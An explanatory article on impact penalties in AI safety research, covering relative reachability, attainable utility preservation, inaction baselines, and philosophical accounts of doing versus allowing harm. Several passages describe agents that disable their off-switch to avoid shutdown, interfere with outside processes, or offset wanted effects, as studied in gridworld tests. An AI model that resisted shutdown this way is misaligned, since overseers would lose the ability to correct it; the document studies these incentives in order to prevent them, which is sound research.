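# Impact penalties in environments without a do-nothing action

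## Impact penalties and the action they compare with

An impact penalty is a term that designers subtract from an artificial agent's reward to limit side effects, meaning changes that the task does not need and that nobody thought to forbid. The penalty grows with how much the agent changes its surroundings. The idea comes from AI safety research, mostly in reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning where an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can.

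An impact penalty has to measure change against something. Most use the no-op, written ∅, an action by which the agent does nothing for one time step. The no-op is easiest to define and understand in small gridworlds, where the agent can stay on its square without harming anyone. Other environments have no such action, several candidates for it, or one that causes harm, such as letting go of the controls while driving at speed.

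*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a robot that has to carry a box across a room without breaking the vases on the way. The reward covers only the arrival of the box, so a robot that saves a second by walking through a vase scores better than one that walks around it. Designers could add separate penalties for harming vases, lamps and the cat, but they could never list everything the robot should leave unharmed.

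Forbidding all irreversible change does not work either. Krakovna and colleagues compare the vase with an omelette, which nobody can make without breaking eggs. A rule that the agent must always be able to restore the starting state would protect the vase, but it would also forbid the omelette, however much the cook wanted it. A penalty lets a large enough reward outweigh an irreversible change, so the agent would break eggs to make an omelette but would not break a vase for the small gain from a shortcut.

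### States, actions and values

Work on impact penalties usually describes the world as a Markov decision process. This consists of a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a reward function $R(s,a)$, a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less, and a transition function $p(s' \mid s,a)$, which gives the probability of reaching state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state.

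The Q-value of an action is the total discounted reward that the agent can expect if it takes that action now and acts as well as possible from then on:

$$Q_R(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\,\max_{a'} Q_R(s',a')$$

The value of a state, $V_R(s)$, is the Q-value of the best action in it. A Q-value assumes that the agent acts as well as possible after taking the action, and this assumption can hide a slow-acting side effect.

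With these pieces the general form of an impact penalty is short. At each step the agent receives

$$R(s_t,a_t) - \lambda \, d(s_{t+1};\, s'_{t+1})$$

Here $s_{t+1}$ is the state the agent's action led to, and $s'_{t+1}$ is the baseline state from which the penalty measures change. The deviation measure $d$ turns the difference between them into a number, and λ sets how much weight that number gets relative to the task. (Krakovna and colleagues write β for λ.) The baseline and the deviation measure are separate choices, and each can cause its own problems.

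### Three baselines

The obvious baseline is the starting state, $s'_t = s_0$. It works when only the agent moves. Krakovna and colleagues built a small test world to show what happens when other things move too. A conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer, who eats it at the end of the belt. The agent's task is to reach a goal square elsewhere, which takes the same number of steps whether or not it touches the dish. Once the customer has eaten the sushi, the world can never return to its starting state. An agent penalized when the starting state becomes unreachable therefore has a reason to take the sushi off the belt. Researchers use the term "interference" for an incentive to stop changes that the agent did not cause.

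The inaction baseline removes that incentive. Its baseline state, $s'_t = s_t^{(0)}$, is the state the world would be in now if the agent had taken the no-op at every step from the beginning. The customer eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent receives no penalty for it.

Krakovna and colleagues used a second belt to show a different problem that then arises. This belt carries a vase that will smash at the end, and the agent earns a reward for lifting it off. The baseline is the world where the agent never acted, in which the vase breaks. The rescued vase is therefore a deviation from the baseline, and the agent is penalized at every step while the vase stays whole. The agent does best by lifting the vase off, collecting the reward, and putting the vase back on the belt to be smashed. This is offsetting, an incentive to undo effects, including wanted ones, to return to the baseline.

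Some offsetting is desirable. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, point out that a robot that opens the front door to fetch groceries should close it again. They worry about undoing a change long afterwards, when other people have already made plans around it.

To prevent offsetting, *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) moves the point of comparison forward. Its stepwise inaction baseline, $s'_t = s_t^{(t-1)}$, is the state that would have resulted if the agent had acted exactly as it did up to the previous step and then taken the no-op instead of its latest action. The agent is penalized only once for lifting the vase, when it lifts it. On the next step, the comparison starts from a world in which the vase is already safe, so putting it back would count as a new change.

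Turner and colleagues read each baseline as a guess about how the world comes to suit human purposes. The starting-state baseline fits a world that people put in order before the agent arrived. The inaction baseline fits one that processes already under way will put in order if left alone, and the stepwise baseline fits one in which people and processes keep adjusting to what the agent does. The stepwise guess is the most realistic for an agent that works among people. It also depends most on the no-op, since the agent must have one available at every state it passes through, including states it would never have reached by doing nothing.

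The stepwise baseline can also miss delayed effects. If the agent puts an intact vase onto the belt, the vase is still intact one step later, so the comparison finds little wrong. By the time the vase breaks, the breakage is part of the baseline. Rollouts, which simulate what follows from a state under a stated policy, fix this. The penalty simulates one branch where the agent acted and one where it did not, with the agent taking the no-op from then on in both, and compares the results. The vase breaks in the branch where the agent put it on the belt, so the comparison includes the delayed damage.

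### Relative reachability and attainable utility

The simplest deviation measure is how hard it has become to get back to the baseline state. Krakovna and colleagues define the reachability of state $y$ from state $x$ as

$$\mathrm{reach}(x;y) = \max_\pi \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma_r^{\,N_\pi(x;y)}\right]$$

where $N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps that policy $\pi$ takes to get from $x$ to $y$, and $\gamma_r$ is a discount of its own, at most 1. One minus the reachability of the baseline gives a penalty, but a crude one. Any irreversible act brings it to its maximum of 1, so an agent that has broken one vase pays no more for breaking a hundred.

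Relative reachability, their replacement, looks at all the states that the agent could still have reached from the baseline and averages the loss:

$$d_{RR}(s_t;s'_t) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S}\max\big(\mathrm{reach}(s'_t;s) - \mathrm{reach}(s_t;s),\,0\big)$$

Suppose a robot is in a room with two vases that it can break but not mend. If $\gamma_r = 1$, the deviation depends only on whether the robot can reach a state, not on how long that takes. With both vases intact, the robot can reach four states: both vases whole, only the left one whole, only the right one whole, or neither whole. Breaking one vase makes two of the four states unreachable, for a deviation of 0.5, and breaking both makes three unreachable, for a deviation of 0.75.

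Attainable utility preservation (AUP), the method of Turner and colleagues, replaces states with goals. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions $R_1,\dots,R_N$, which need have nothing to do with the task, and the penalty measures how much an action changes the agent's ability to pursue them:

$$\text{Penalty}(s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{N}\big|Q_{R_i}(s,a) - Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)\big|$$

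$$\text{Scale}(s) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)$$

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\text{Penalty}(s,a)}{\text{Scale}(s)}$$

The penalty is meant to limit the damage when designers reward the wrong thing. They can correct the reward function once they notice the mistake, but that is too late if the agent has already wrecked the equipment. Spilt paint interferes with many goals, probably including the one the designers intended. An agent that stays able to achieve a range of arbitrary goals will therefore tend to stay able to achieve the right one. This argument assumes that the two abilities are correlated, and experiments lend it some support. In the gridworlds of Turner and colleagues, five randomly generated auxiliary goals were enough.

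The two measures also differ in that relative reachability penalizes only losses, while AUP penalizes gains as well. Penalizing gains matters when an agent can disable its off-switch. If the agent foresees that doing nothing will lead to its being shut down, disabling the switch increases what it can attain. AUP penalizes that increase, but a penalty on losses alone does not.

### One calculation in a quiet room

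A robot stands on the second of three squares in a row. Its charger is on the first square and a vase is on the third. It can step left, step right or take the no-op, and stepping right breaks the vase. The first of two auxiliary goals gives a reward of 1 for every time step that begins with the vase whole. The second gives a reward of 1 for every time step that the robot begins on the charger. With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 at every step forever has a discounted value of $1/(1-0.9) = 10$.

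If the robot stands still, the vase goal keeps its full value of 10. The charger goal is worth $0.9^2 \times 10 = 8.1$, because the robot loses one step by waiting and another by walking. The scale is their sum, 18.1. The same calculation applies to the other actions.

| Action | Q-value, vase goal | Q-value, charger goal | Penalty | Penalty divided by scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No-op (∅) | 10 | 8.1 | 0 | 0 |
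| Step left | 10 | 9 | 0.9 | 0.05 |
| Step right, breaking the vase | 1 | 7.29 | 9.81 | 0.54 |

At λ = 0.67, the default of Turner and colleagues, breaking the vase reduces the robot's reward by about 0.36, and stepping towards the charger reduces it by about 0.03. The penalty for one broken vase equals that for eleven such steps, so the robot will take a fairly long detour to avoid breaking it. The vase penalty is larger because the robot can walk back from a square but cannot mend a vase, even though nobody specified that vases matter more than floor squares.

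### Where the no-op enters

All of this depends on the agent having a do-nothing action, which the papers assume in passing. Krakovna and colleagues assume a special action that "has the same effect as the agent being turned off" for one time step. Turner and colleagues assume one "for which the agent does nothing". On a grid, both descriptions refer to the same action, but in other environments they may not. AUP uses the no-op in four separate ways.

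The do-nothing action supplies the comparison term, $Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)$. Subtracting it cancels changes that would have happened anyway, such as the movement of a clock's hands, and leaves the agent's own contribution. In the room above, every penalty is a distance from the top row of the table. The penalty for breaking the vase is large because standing still would have left the vase whole.

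The no-op also sets the penalty's scale. Auxiliary rewards have no natural unit, and doubling them all would double the penalty, so AUP divides the penalty by the total auxiliary value the agent could attain after doing nothing. This gives λ a fixed meaning across environments. In the gridworlds, reaching the goal earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode, after which no auxiliary goal is attainable. Every $Q_{R_i}$ for that move is then zero, so the unscaled penalty equals the scale and the agent receives $1 - \lambda$. If λ is above 1, the agent never finishes the task. Turner and colleagues also allow scaling by the penalty of some mild action, which would reduce the dependence on ∅ in the scale but not in the rest of the penalty.

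Rollouts require repeated no-ops. A Q-value assumes optimal behavior from the next step onward, which can hide a delayed effect. Turner and colleagues describe an agent that will be switched off unless it disables the switch within two steps, with staying on as the only auxiliary goal. An agent that waits one step can still disable the switch on the next, so comparing the Q-values of disabling and waiting gives a penalty of only 1. Comparing with actual shutdown would give $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 250 at their setting of $\gamma = 0.996$. Their planning agents therefore simulate the action followed by no-ops up to the ninth time step, and compare that with no-ops throughout. This requires that the agent can do nothing for several steps in a row, whether or not it took the action first, without the inaction itself causing damage.

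Finally, the no-op always has zero penalty, because for $a = \varnothing$ each term of the penalty is a number minus itself, whatever the auxiliary goals and weight. A designer can therefore count on the agent becoming inactive if λ is raised far enough. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) measured this in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, using a task in SafeLife, a game built on Conway's Game of Life. As they raised the final weight from 0.1 to 5, the agent's side-effect score fell from 2.19 to zero and its reward fell from 30.9 to zero, because it had stopped moving. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) prove that, under mild conditions, an AUP-like penalty has a weight beyond which the agent always selects the baseline action, which makes the agent only as safe as that action.

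### The assumption in recent work

Overman and Bayati restate AUP with "a distinguished baseline action" in both the penalty and the scale, and other recent papers also compare against such an action. Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism*, train agents that must decide whether to smash a vat to free a person trapped inside. The available actions are up, down, left, right, smash and "noop". The side-effect penalty measures how far $Q_i(s,a)$ falls below $Q_i(s,\varnothing)$, averaged over randomly generated goals. They chose the stepwise inaction baseline partly so that not acting incurs no penalty. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) also assumes a do-nothing action, for software agents that handle business systems. It defines a side effect as a change to designated outside components,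 such as ledgers or production systems, that the agent cannot freely reverse, measured relative to a "null (or contractually identified no-op) action".

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, studies corrigibility, an agent's willingness to accept correction and shutdown. In his one-step game, the assistant can act, wait for a human's approval or switch itself off. None of these is a no-op. He adds a "symbolic inaction" that leaves the world exactly as it is, but it appears only in the penalty and the assistant cannot choose it. This gives the penalty something to compare with, but the assistant no longer has an action whose penalty is zero by definition. The comparison is also with a world that stands still for one step, which differs from a world that runs on without the agent. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*,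 also use the symbol ∅, but for the dynamics of a world in which nobody deploys the agent.

### The gridworld tests of 2018 to 2020

The experiments that established these designs are small and old. Krakovna and colleagues trained simple learning agents on the sushi belt, the vase belt and a world where the agent can irreversibly push a box into a corner. They scored each agent from 0 for the unwanted behaviour to 1 for the best behaviour.

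On the sushi belt, relative reachability and attainable utility with the starting-state baseline both scored 0, while an agent with no penalty scored 0.8. On the vase belt, the inaction baseline produced offsetting in most variants. The exceptions included penalties that ignored reversible changes. Lifting a vase is reversible, so under these penalties there was nothing to offset. With the stepwise baseline, relative reachability and attainable utility did well in all three worlds. Krakovna and colleagues picked λ for each penalty by its score on the true objective, which a designer could not observe in practice, so these results show each penalty at its best. They also used a perfect model of the environment to work out what the no-op would have led to.

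Turner and colleagues ran a similar comparison in five worlds, removing one design choice at a time. In four of them, the agent had to reach a goal without wedging a crate in a corner (Options), bumping into a pacing human (Damage), disabling an off-switch (Correction) or stopping a pallet on its way to a person (Interference). In the fifth (Offset), it had to rescue a vase from a conveyor belt without putting it back.

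| Variant | Options | Damage | Correction | Offset | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUP with stepwise baseline and rollouts | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| AUP without rollouts | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| AUP with starting-state baseline | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| AUP with inaction baseline | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| AUP counting losses only | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
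| Relative reachability with inaction baseline | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |
| No penalty | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |

The failures occur where the theory predicts. Relative reachability does poorly here largely because of the baseline it was run with and the rule that it penalizes only losses. Turner and colleagues expected it to pass all five worlds with their own baseline and rule instead.

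SafeLife was a harder test than the gridworlds, with billions of states instead of dozens. Turner and colleagues used a single auxiliary goal, which a neural network derived from random exploration, and dropped the scale term. In the task with randomly spawning cells, AUP earned 111% of the reward of an unpenalised learner and caused 39% of its side effects. In another task, which rewarded removing red cells, it cut side effects by only a quarter.

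None of these tests challenged the no-op as a baseline. In every gridworld the agent could safely stay on its square, and whatever happened around it was either what the designers wanted or a loss that its task was to prevent. SafeLife is a slight exception because cells next to the agent can't come alive or die, so an agent disturbs a moving pattern merely by standing beside it. Krakovna and colleagues raised the harder case of a car on a winding road in their closing remarks.

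## What counts as doing nothing

A self-driving car halfway round a bend has no clear equivalent to staying on the same square in a gridworld. Its software can hold the wheel where it is, let it go, hand control to the driver or brake, and an engineer could describe any of these as doing nothing. On the podcast AXRP, Victoria Krakovna, first author on the relative reachability paper, said that a no-op usually makes inaction well defined in toy environments, but that in the real world it is "not so well defined".

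### Five meanings of the no-op

Doing nothing can mean that an agent sends no command to its motors or software tools. It can mean that the agent is off for one time step, which is how Krakovna and colleagues define the no-op. Naiff and Goel also discuss a default world where nobody ever turned the agent on. In everyday speech, "it did nothing" can mean that the agent did what everyone expected, or did something harmless.

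The five senses of "doing nothing" all describe the same behavior for a cleaning robot on its dock at night with no cleaning due, but each describes a different behavior for a self-driving car entering a bend.

| Meaning of "doing nothing" | Cleaning robot on its dock | Car entering a bend at 100 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Sends no command | Stays on the dock | Keeps its last steering angle or lets the wheel straighten, depending on the hardware |
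| Is off for one step | Stays on the dock | Coasts for the length of the step |
| Was never started | Stays on the dock | Stands in the garage, or is on the road with a person driving |
| Does what people expect | Stays on the dock | Follows the bend |
| Does something harmless | Stays on the dock | Slows down and stops at the roadside |

The harm a single no-op can do depends on how long the time step is. At 100 km/h a car covers about 28 meters a second. If the software acts ten times a second, the car coasts for less than three meters during a no-op, and the next command can still correct its course. If the software acts every three seconds, the car coasts for more than 80 meters and has probably left the road. A short step gives no protection once the penalty uses rollouts, because thirty no-ops of a tenth of a second also last three seconds.

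Marklund and colleagues list two more candidates from neighboring research. Some authors compare an agent's performance with what happens without optimization. Vanessa Kosoy proposed comparing it with an agent that hands every decision to a human. Both baselines are used to measure how well an agent performs, whereas an impact penalty needs a baseline for measuring how much it changes. Handing over control can be a car's null action only if someone is ready to take the wheel. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) describes a car that will hit a stationary vehicle in eight seconds, while its manufacturer allows the driver ten seconds to respond to an alert.

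### Where the no-op is missing, ambiguous, harmful or costly

Some environments have no null action. A chess player must move, even when every legal move makes their position worse. Choice-based text games continue only when the player picks an option. Overman and Bayati faced this problem with MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of such games in which human annotations mark harm, deception and other ethical violations. The player sees about five options at a time, none of them an explicit no-op, so Overman and Bayati used the option with the fewest violations as the baseline action.

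The "Always No-Op" agent, which always picks this option, earned an average reward of 35.0 over 100 steps in one game, against 54.0 for an agent that only maximized reward. This no-op is harmless, at least compared with the other options, but it still advances the story.

A robot arm has more than one action that could count as doing nothing. With zero torque, the motors exert no force, so the arm sags under its own weight and lowers whatever it is carrying. Holding position keeps the arm up, but the motors have to exert force, including against anyone who gets in the way. Holding position is the better null action when the gripper is holding a full cup, but zero torque may be better when the arm has pinned someone's hand against a wall.

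The same ambiguity exists without any hardware. In *Counterfactual harm*, Richens, Beard and Thompson describe an AI assistant that manages $80 Alice has invested in the stock market. It can multiply the investment by any factor from 0 to 20, make a trade that adds $10 to her return, or cancel the investment and return the $80. They treat leaving the investment unchanged as the default. Someone who thinks of inaction as avoiding risk might instead have chosen returning the $80 as the default.

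In other cases the null action is clear enough but harmful. Naiff and Goel give the example of a self-driving car that crashes because it does nothing in a curve. They say the same problem applies to any task that needs a sequence of actions over time and in which a sudden interruption causes damage. Compared with doing nothing in the curve, ordinary competent driving is a large change because it prevents a crash.

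A null action can also be safe but keep the agent from earning reward. *AtariBench* (2026) tests how well models that take in both images and text play Atari games. In some of these games, the player has to press start after losing a life before the next ball appears. A model that fails to detect this can leave the game stalled, which does no further damage but earns the model no more points until it presses start.

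One environment can move between these categories as its state changes. Doing nothing is harmless when the car is parked but dangerous when it is in a bend. The choice of null action doesn't matter much while the robot arm is resting on a table. In the Atari game, waiting is safe before the serve, but the player can lose a life by waiting once the ball is in play. If a designer checks the no-op only in the starting state, the result may therefore not hold in later states.

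### When people are waiting for an answer

Naiff and Goel suggest an empty string as the do-nothing output for a system that acts by writing text. The effect of an empty string depends on the software that receives it. *AtariBench* replaces invalid outputs with a no-op, so a model that wrote nothing usable would leave the joystick alone. In other systems, an empty reply can trigger an action. Many machines, for example, have a watchdog timer that restarts them or shuts them down unless their software sends a signal at regular intervals.

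People can react to silence too. Suppose a hospital uses a language model to check prescriptions for dangerous combinations, and the pharmacist hands out everything that the model does not flag. She then treats an empty string as approval. If the hospital had never installed the model, she would have checked the prescription herself, so sending an empty string leads to a different result from having no model at all. The harmless output would be a message that the check had failed.

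The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* cites Philippa Foot's example of an actor who spoils a performance by failing to turn up. He seems to do harm through inaction, because everyone else has arranged the evening around him. In the reverse case, from Jonathan Bennett, a benefactor lets a starving child die by phoning her attorney to cancel a regular payment. She acts, yet she seems only to allow the death. Philosophers dispute both readings, but the cases suggest that whether an agent sent a signal is a poor test of inaction. An empty string is a reasonable no-op for a system whose output nobody depends on. If people are waiting for the output, designers have to find out what those people will do when no answer comes.

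### Comatose drivers and empty roads

In an online forum discussion of what makes an event feel impactful to a person, Krakovna suggested that the natural way to measure an agent's impact on someone is to compare what the agent did with doing nothing, as in the stepwise inaction baseline. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, proposed comparing it with what the person expected the agent to do. The two comparisons often give the same answer. People don't expect a particular stranger to steal their wallet, so a thief has an impact by either measure.

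Shah used ordinary traffic to show how the stepwise baseline can differ from a comparison with what you expected. The stepwise baseline compares each moment with one in which all the other drivers suddenly fall comatose, so their cars crash and you end up stuck in an enormous traffic jam. By this measure, the other drivers have a huge impact on you all the time, just by continuing to drive. If you instead compare their driving with what you expected, normal driving has almost no impact, but a driver who actually fell comatose and caused an accident would have a large one.

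Krakovna accepted that the stepwise baseline has problems, but she defended the broader idea of comparing with inaction. The inaction baseline goes back to the beginning, so the other driver never left the garage and nobody falls asleep at the wheel. Shah replied that it isn't clear where the beginning is, because a person's life isn't divided into episodes with a definite start, as reinforcement learning is. He also pointed out that if all the drivers had stayed in their garages, the roads would always be empty, so you would feel an impact from other people whenever you couldn't drive at 120 miles an hour, which also seems wrong.

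Krakovna's objections to using expectations as the baseline were mainly practical. This baseline still requires imagining a counterfactual world, the one in which things went as expected. It also requires a lot of subjective information that may be hard to get from people. A person may not even have a single expectation. She gave the example of being surprised by someone's behavior while also feeling that she should have seen it coming. Shah agreed that he had no clear way to code his baseline. He meant it to predict what people would call impactful, and he had no strong opinion about which baseline would work best in a penalty meant to prevent catastrophes. He suspected that there might be no natural baseline.

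Shah's driving example is a good argument against the stepwise no-op, since an account of impact should not treat normal traffic as a constant large impact. His alternative, which measures impact against what people expect, would be risky as a penalty even if those expectations were easy to measure. Once a household gets used to a robot that breaks vases, it expects each new breakage, so the measured impact falls towards zero.

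On AXRP, Krakovna described further problems with both inaction baselines. When the robot fetching groceries opens the front door, the stepwise baseline resets to a house with its door open. Closing the door then counts as a departure from the default, even though leaving it open lets in wind and burglars. A baseline in which the agent never acted at all becomes less relevant the longer the agent runs, because that world drifts further from the actual one. Resetting the baseline after each completed subtask might help, but she called that ad hoc and thought there might be no elegant answer.

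### Most ways of moving

Moral philosophers have tried to distinguish doing from not doing without relying on what anyone expects. One proposal resembles defining the no-op as the agent never having been started. Under it, an agent does harm if the harm would not have happened had the agent never existed, and otherwise merely allows it. This correctly classifies pushing someone's head under water as doing harm and failing to rescue a drowning swimmer as allowing it.

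The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two counterexamples. In Shelly Kagan's, a king refuses to feed his younger brother, who has squandered his inheritance and starves. If the king had never existed, the brother would have had the throne and plenty to eat, so the test counts the king as killing his brother when he only let him die. In Frances Howard-Snyder's, an SS officer tortures someone to death, but a colleague would have done the same if the officer had stayed at home, so the test counts the officer as merely allowing the death. The same problem could affect any comparison with a world where nobody deployed the agent, since someone else might have deployed a similar one.

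Woollard, in *Most Ways I could Move*, considers Bennett's account one of the most promising attempts to distinguish acts from omissions. Bennett's *Positive and Negative Relevance* (1983) starts with an open gate at a railway crossing. The gate may be open because someone opened it, or because someone who could have closed it didn't. Bennett calls the person's conduct positively relevant to the open gate in the first case and negatively relevant in the second.

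A skeptic could reply that the difference is only one of vocabulary. Bennett imagines a verb, "to ose", that means not to close. If we said the accident happened because the keeper osed the gate, the omission would sound like an act. Programmers make this kind of choice whenever they define an action set. They can list "hold position" as a separate action or treat it as the absence of all the others, and the arm behaves the same either way.

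Bennett proposes a test that does not depend on words like "not". Sepielli's *How to Challenge Common-Sense Morality* describes it as considering all the ways the person could have moved their body. The person did the harm if few of those movements would have led to it, and allowed it if most would have. Bennett illustrates the test with two stories. In the first, a vehicle stands unbraked on a slope above a cliff, and someone pushes it over. This is doing, because few of the movements that person could have made would have sent the vehicle rolling. In the second, the vehicle is already rolling, and someone who could put a rock in its way does not. This is allowing, because most of the movements that person could have made would have left the rock where it was.

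The same test applies to the driver in the bend. Most of the things he could do with the wheel would take the car off the road, so by this test he has allowed the crash if he lets go and the car crashes, whereas steering round the bend is something he does. This matches the ordinary view that letting go is inaction, but it does not make letting go any less dangerous.

A no-op is harder to derive from Bennett's test, because the test judges conduct relative to one result at a time. For the robot on its dock, most available movements would leave a vase across the room intact, so standing still counts as inaction with respect to the vase. Hardly any of them would leave the robot on the dock, so standing still counts as actively staying there. An impact penalty needs one null action for each state, but Bennett's test can give a different answer for each consequence. The answer also depends on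 how one counts the available movements. Dividing "turn left" into ten angles while keeping "turn right" as a single action changes the proportion of movements that lead to a given result, even though the car can do exactly what it could before.

The main criticism Bennett reports is that his analysis can count stillness as an act. Suppose a bomb will go off unless a motion sensor detects some movement within a minute, and the person in the room stands perfectly still. Almost any movement would have prevented the explosion, so by Bennett's test the person made it happen. Bennett denies that this is a defect. For machines he seems to be right, since silence has this kind of effect on a watchdog timer. But if we accept his reply, the no-op loses its special status, because no bodily state, not even complete stillness, is guaranteed to count as inaction.

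Bennett also doubts that the difference between doing and allowing matters morally in itself. People usually have a better excuse for what they allow. It is generally easier to avoid opening a gate than to get to one in time to close it, and most people who could have prevented some distant accident didn't know they could. Someone who only has to flip a switch, and knows it, has neither excuse. If Bennett is right, correctly identifying an agent's inaction gives no reason to think that inaction is acceptable, and so no reason to give it a penalty of zero.

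### Default actions and default utilities

Defining harm requires the same choice of reference. On a common account, which Richens and colleagues adopt, an action harms a person if she would have been better off had the agent not performed it. That wording suggests a comparison with doing nothing, but they prefer to compare with a default action or policy that fits the question. For example, one compares a medicine with a placebo to find out whether it is harmful, and a doctor's decision with standard clinical practice to find out whether it was negligent.

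For a finite number of possible outcomes, their definition is

$$h(a,x,y) = \sum_{y^*} P(Y_{\bar a} = y^* \mid a,x,y)\,\max\{0,\; U(\bar a,x,y^*) - U(a,x,y)\}$$

$a$ is the action the agent took, $x$ the circumstances and $y$ the outcome. The default action is $\bar a$, and $y^*$ is an outcome it might have led to instead. $U$ measures how good the result is for the person. The sum is the average amount by which she would have been better off under the default, ignoring the cases where she would have been worse off. Richens and colleagues have the agent maximize $U - \lambda h$. The term $\lambda h$ has the same form as an impact penalty that counts only losses, measured in one person's welfare.

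The main example in "Counterfactual Harm" is a disease that kills half of those who go untreated. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20% through an allergic reaction. Both have a survival rate of 80%, but only treatment 2 kills people who would have recovered on their own.

The table gives each option's expected harm, meaning the probability that a patient dies who would have lived under the default. The first row contains their results for a default of no treatment. The other rows follow from the same model, in which recovering untreated, resisting treatment 1 and being allergic to treatment 2 are independent.

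| Default action | Harm of no treatment | Harm of treatment 1 | Harm of treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Treatment 1 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.16 |
| Treatment 2 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0 |

The patients and medicines are the same in every row, but how harmful doing nothing is depends on the default. It is harmless by definition if it is the default, and the most harmful of the three options if either treatment is the default.

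Philosophers often test definitions of harm on a case about golf clubs. Alice could give Bob a set of clubs but decides not to. Bob would have been better off with them, but it seems wrong to say that she harmed him. Richens and colleagues measure harm against a default action. Here the default is not giving the clubs, which is what Alice does, so the harm is zero. If Alice is a clerk in a golf shop and Bob has already paid, the default is to hand the clubs over, and keeping them harms him. The default is an input to the calculation, and Richens and colleagues offer no general method for choosing it.

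Beckers and colleagues object that on this definition nobody can do harm by taking the default action. Suppose a doctor prescribes the standard medicine, and a rare allergic reaction leaves the patient far worse off than the disease would have. If following clinical guidelines is the default, the definition counts the harm as zero. Richens and colleagues answer that an action trivially does no harm compared with itself, and that anyone who wants to know what the medicine did should compare it with no treatment. That reply works for someone who reviews a case afterwards and can pick a new comparison. An impact penalty's reference is fixed before the agent acts, so an agent that takes a harmful no-op receives no penalty for it.

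Beckers and colleagues replace the default action with a default utility, a level of welfare that the person could reasonably count on. By their definition, an action harms someone if the person ends up below this level and if taking that action rather than some alternative caused this outcome rather than a better one. In their version of the golf-club case, Batman keeps clubs that he might have given to Robin. The default level is life without the clubs, so Robin has not fallen below it. But if Robin has caddied for Batman for years and received a set every season, the default level includes the clubs, and Batman harms him by keeping them. Similarly, a customer who leaves no tip harms a waiter in the United States, where waiters count on tips, but not in a European country where nobody expects one.

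Under this definition, there is no need to name a do-nothing action, and standard conduct can count as harmful. It still requires a judgement about the default level, for which there is deliberately no general recipe. A fixed level can also miss harm. Richens and colleagues describe a man with one dollar. Alice steals from his credit card, and a sympathetic colleague then gives him the same amount, so he ends up with what he started with. If his default level is one dollar, the theft counts as harmless because he has not fallen below that level.

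The definition still depends on a list of alternatives, as Beckers and colleagues show with their car example. The software steers into the safety fence to avoid a worse collision with a stationary vehicle, and this injures Bob, the driver. They rate Bob's outcome 1 if he is unhurt, 0.5 if the car hits the fence and 0 if it hits the other vehicle, and they set the default level at 1. The manufacturer gave the software two options in this situation, to steer into the fence or not intervene.

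To decide what caused an outcome, their definition lets some facts stay as they were while the action changes. The car never hit the stationary vehicle. If that fact is held fixed, Bob would have been unhurt without the intervention, so steering into the fence harmed him. For cases like this they add a stricter notion, under which an action strictly harms someone only if the alternative would really have left them at least as well off. Not intervening would really have led to the worse collision, so the car did not strictly harm Bob, and the manufacturer can argue that its policy was justified.

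Bob complains that the software should have had a third option, alerting him. He believes he could then have swerved around the vehicle unhurt. If he is right, steering into the fence strictly harmed him compared with an alert. Beckers and colleagues leave that dispute open because it depends on Bob's driving and on which options the manufacturer should have given the car.

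## What goes wrong when no harmless null action exists

An agent with a large enough penalty weight λ always takes the no-op, because the no-op has zero penalty. The same is true of any other action used as the reference. The choice of reference therefore also determines how a very cautious agent behaves, even if the designer only wanted a baseline for calculating the penalty.

Overman and Bayati give the weight at which this happens. In a given state, let $g(a)$ be how much higher the agent's own score is for action $a$ than for the reference action, and let $\Delta(a)$ be the penalty for $a$. The agent takes the reference action in that state once λ reaches

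$$\lambda^* = \max_a \frac{g(a)}{\Delta(a)}$$

The maximum is over all actions except the reference, and $\lambda^*$ counts as zero if none of them scores higher than the reference. When $\lambda$ is at least the largest $\lambda^*$ of any state, the agent takes the reference action in every state. The proof requires finitely many states and actions, and a positive penalty for every action except the reference. The formula accounts for harm done by the reference action only if the agent's own score already counts it.

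### A car with three actions

Suppose a car is travelling at speed, and its software can keep to the lane, brake or release the controls. Releasing the controls is the no-op, because the software then sends no command. The two auxiliary goals could be reaching a garage and carrying a passenger. Releasing the controls would almost certainly wreck the car, leaving it little ability to do either.

| Action | Q-value, goal 1 | Q-value, goal 2 | Task reward | Penalty | Reward after penalty |
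|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep lane | 10 | 8 | 1 | 17 | 1 − 17λ |
| Brake | 9 | 8 | 0.8 | 16 | 0.8 − 16λ |
| Release the controls (∅) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The penalty for keeping the lane is (10 − 0.5) + (8 − 0.5) = 17. The AUP scale is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so dividing by it changes nothing. Keeping the lane scores higher than letting go only when λ is below 1/17, about 0.059. At λ = 0.67, the default of Turner and colleagues, keeping the lane scores −10.4, while letting go and crashing scores 0. If keeping the lane were the reference action, letting go would get the penalty of 17 instead.

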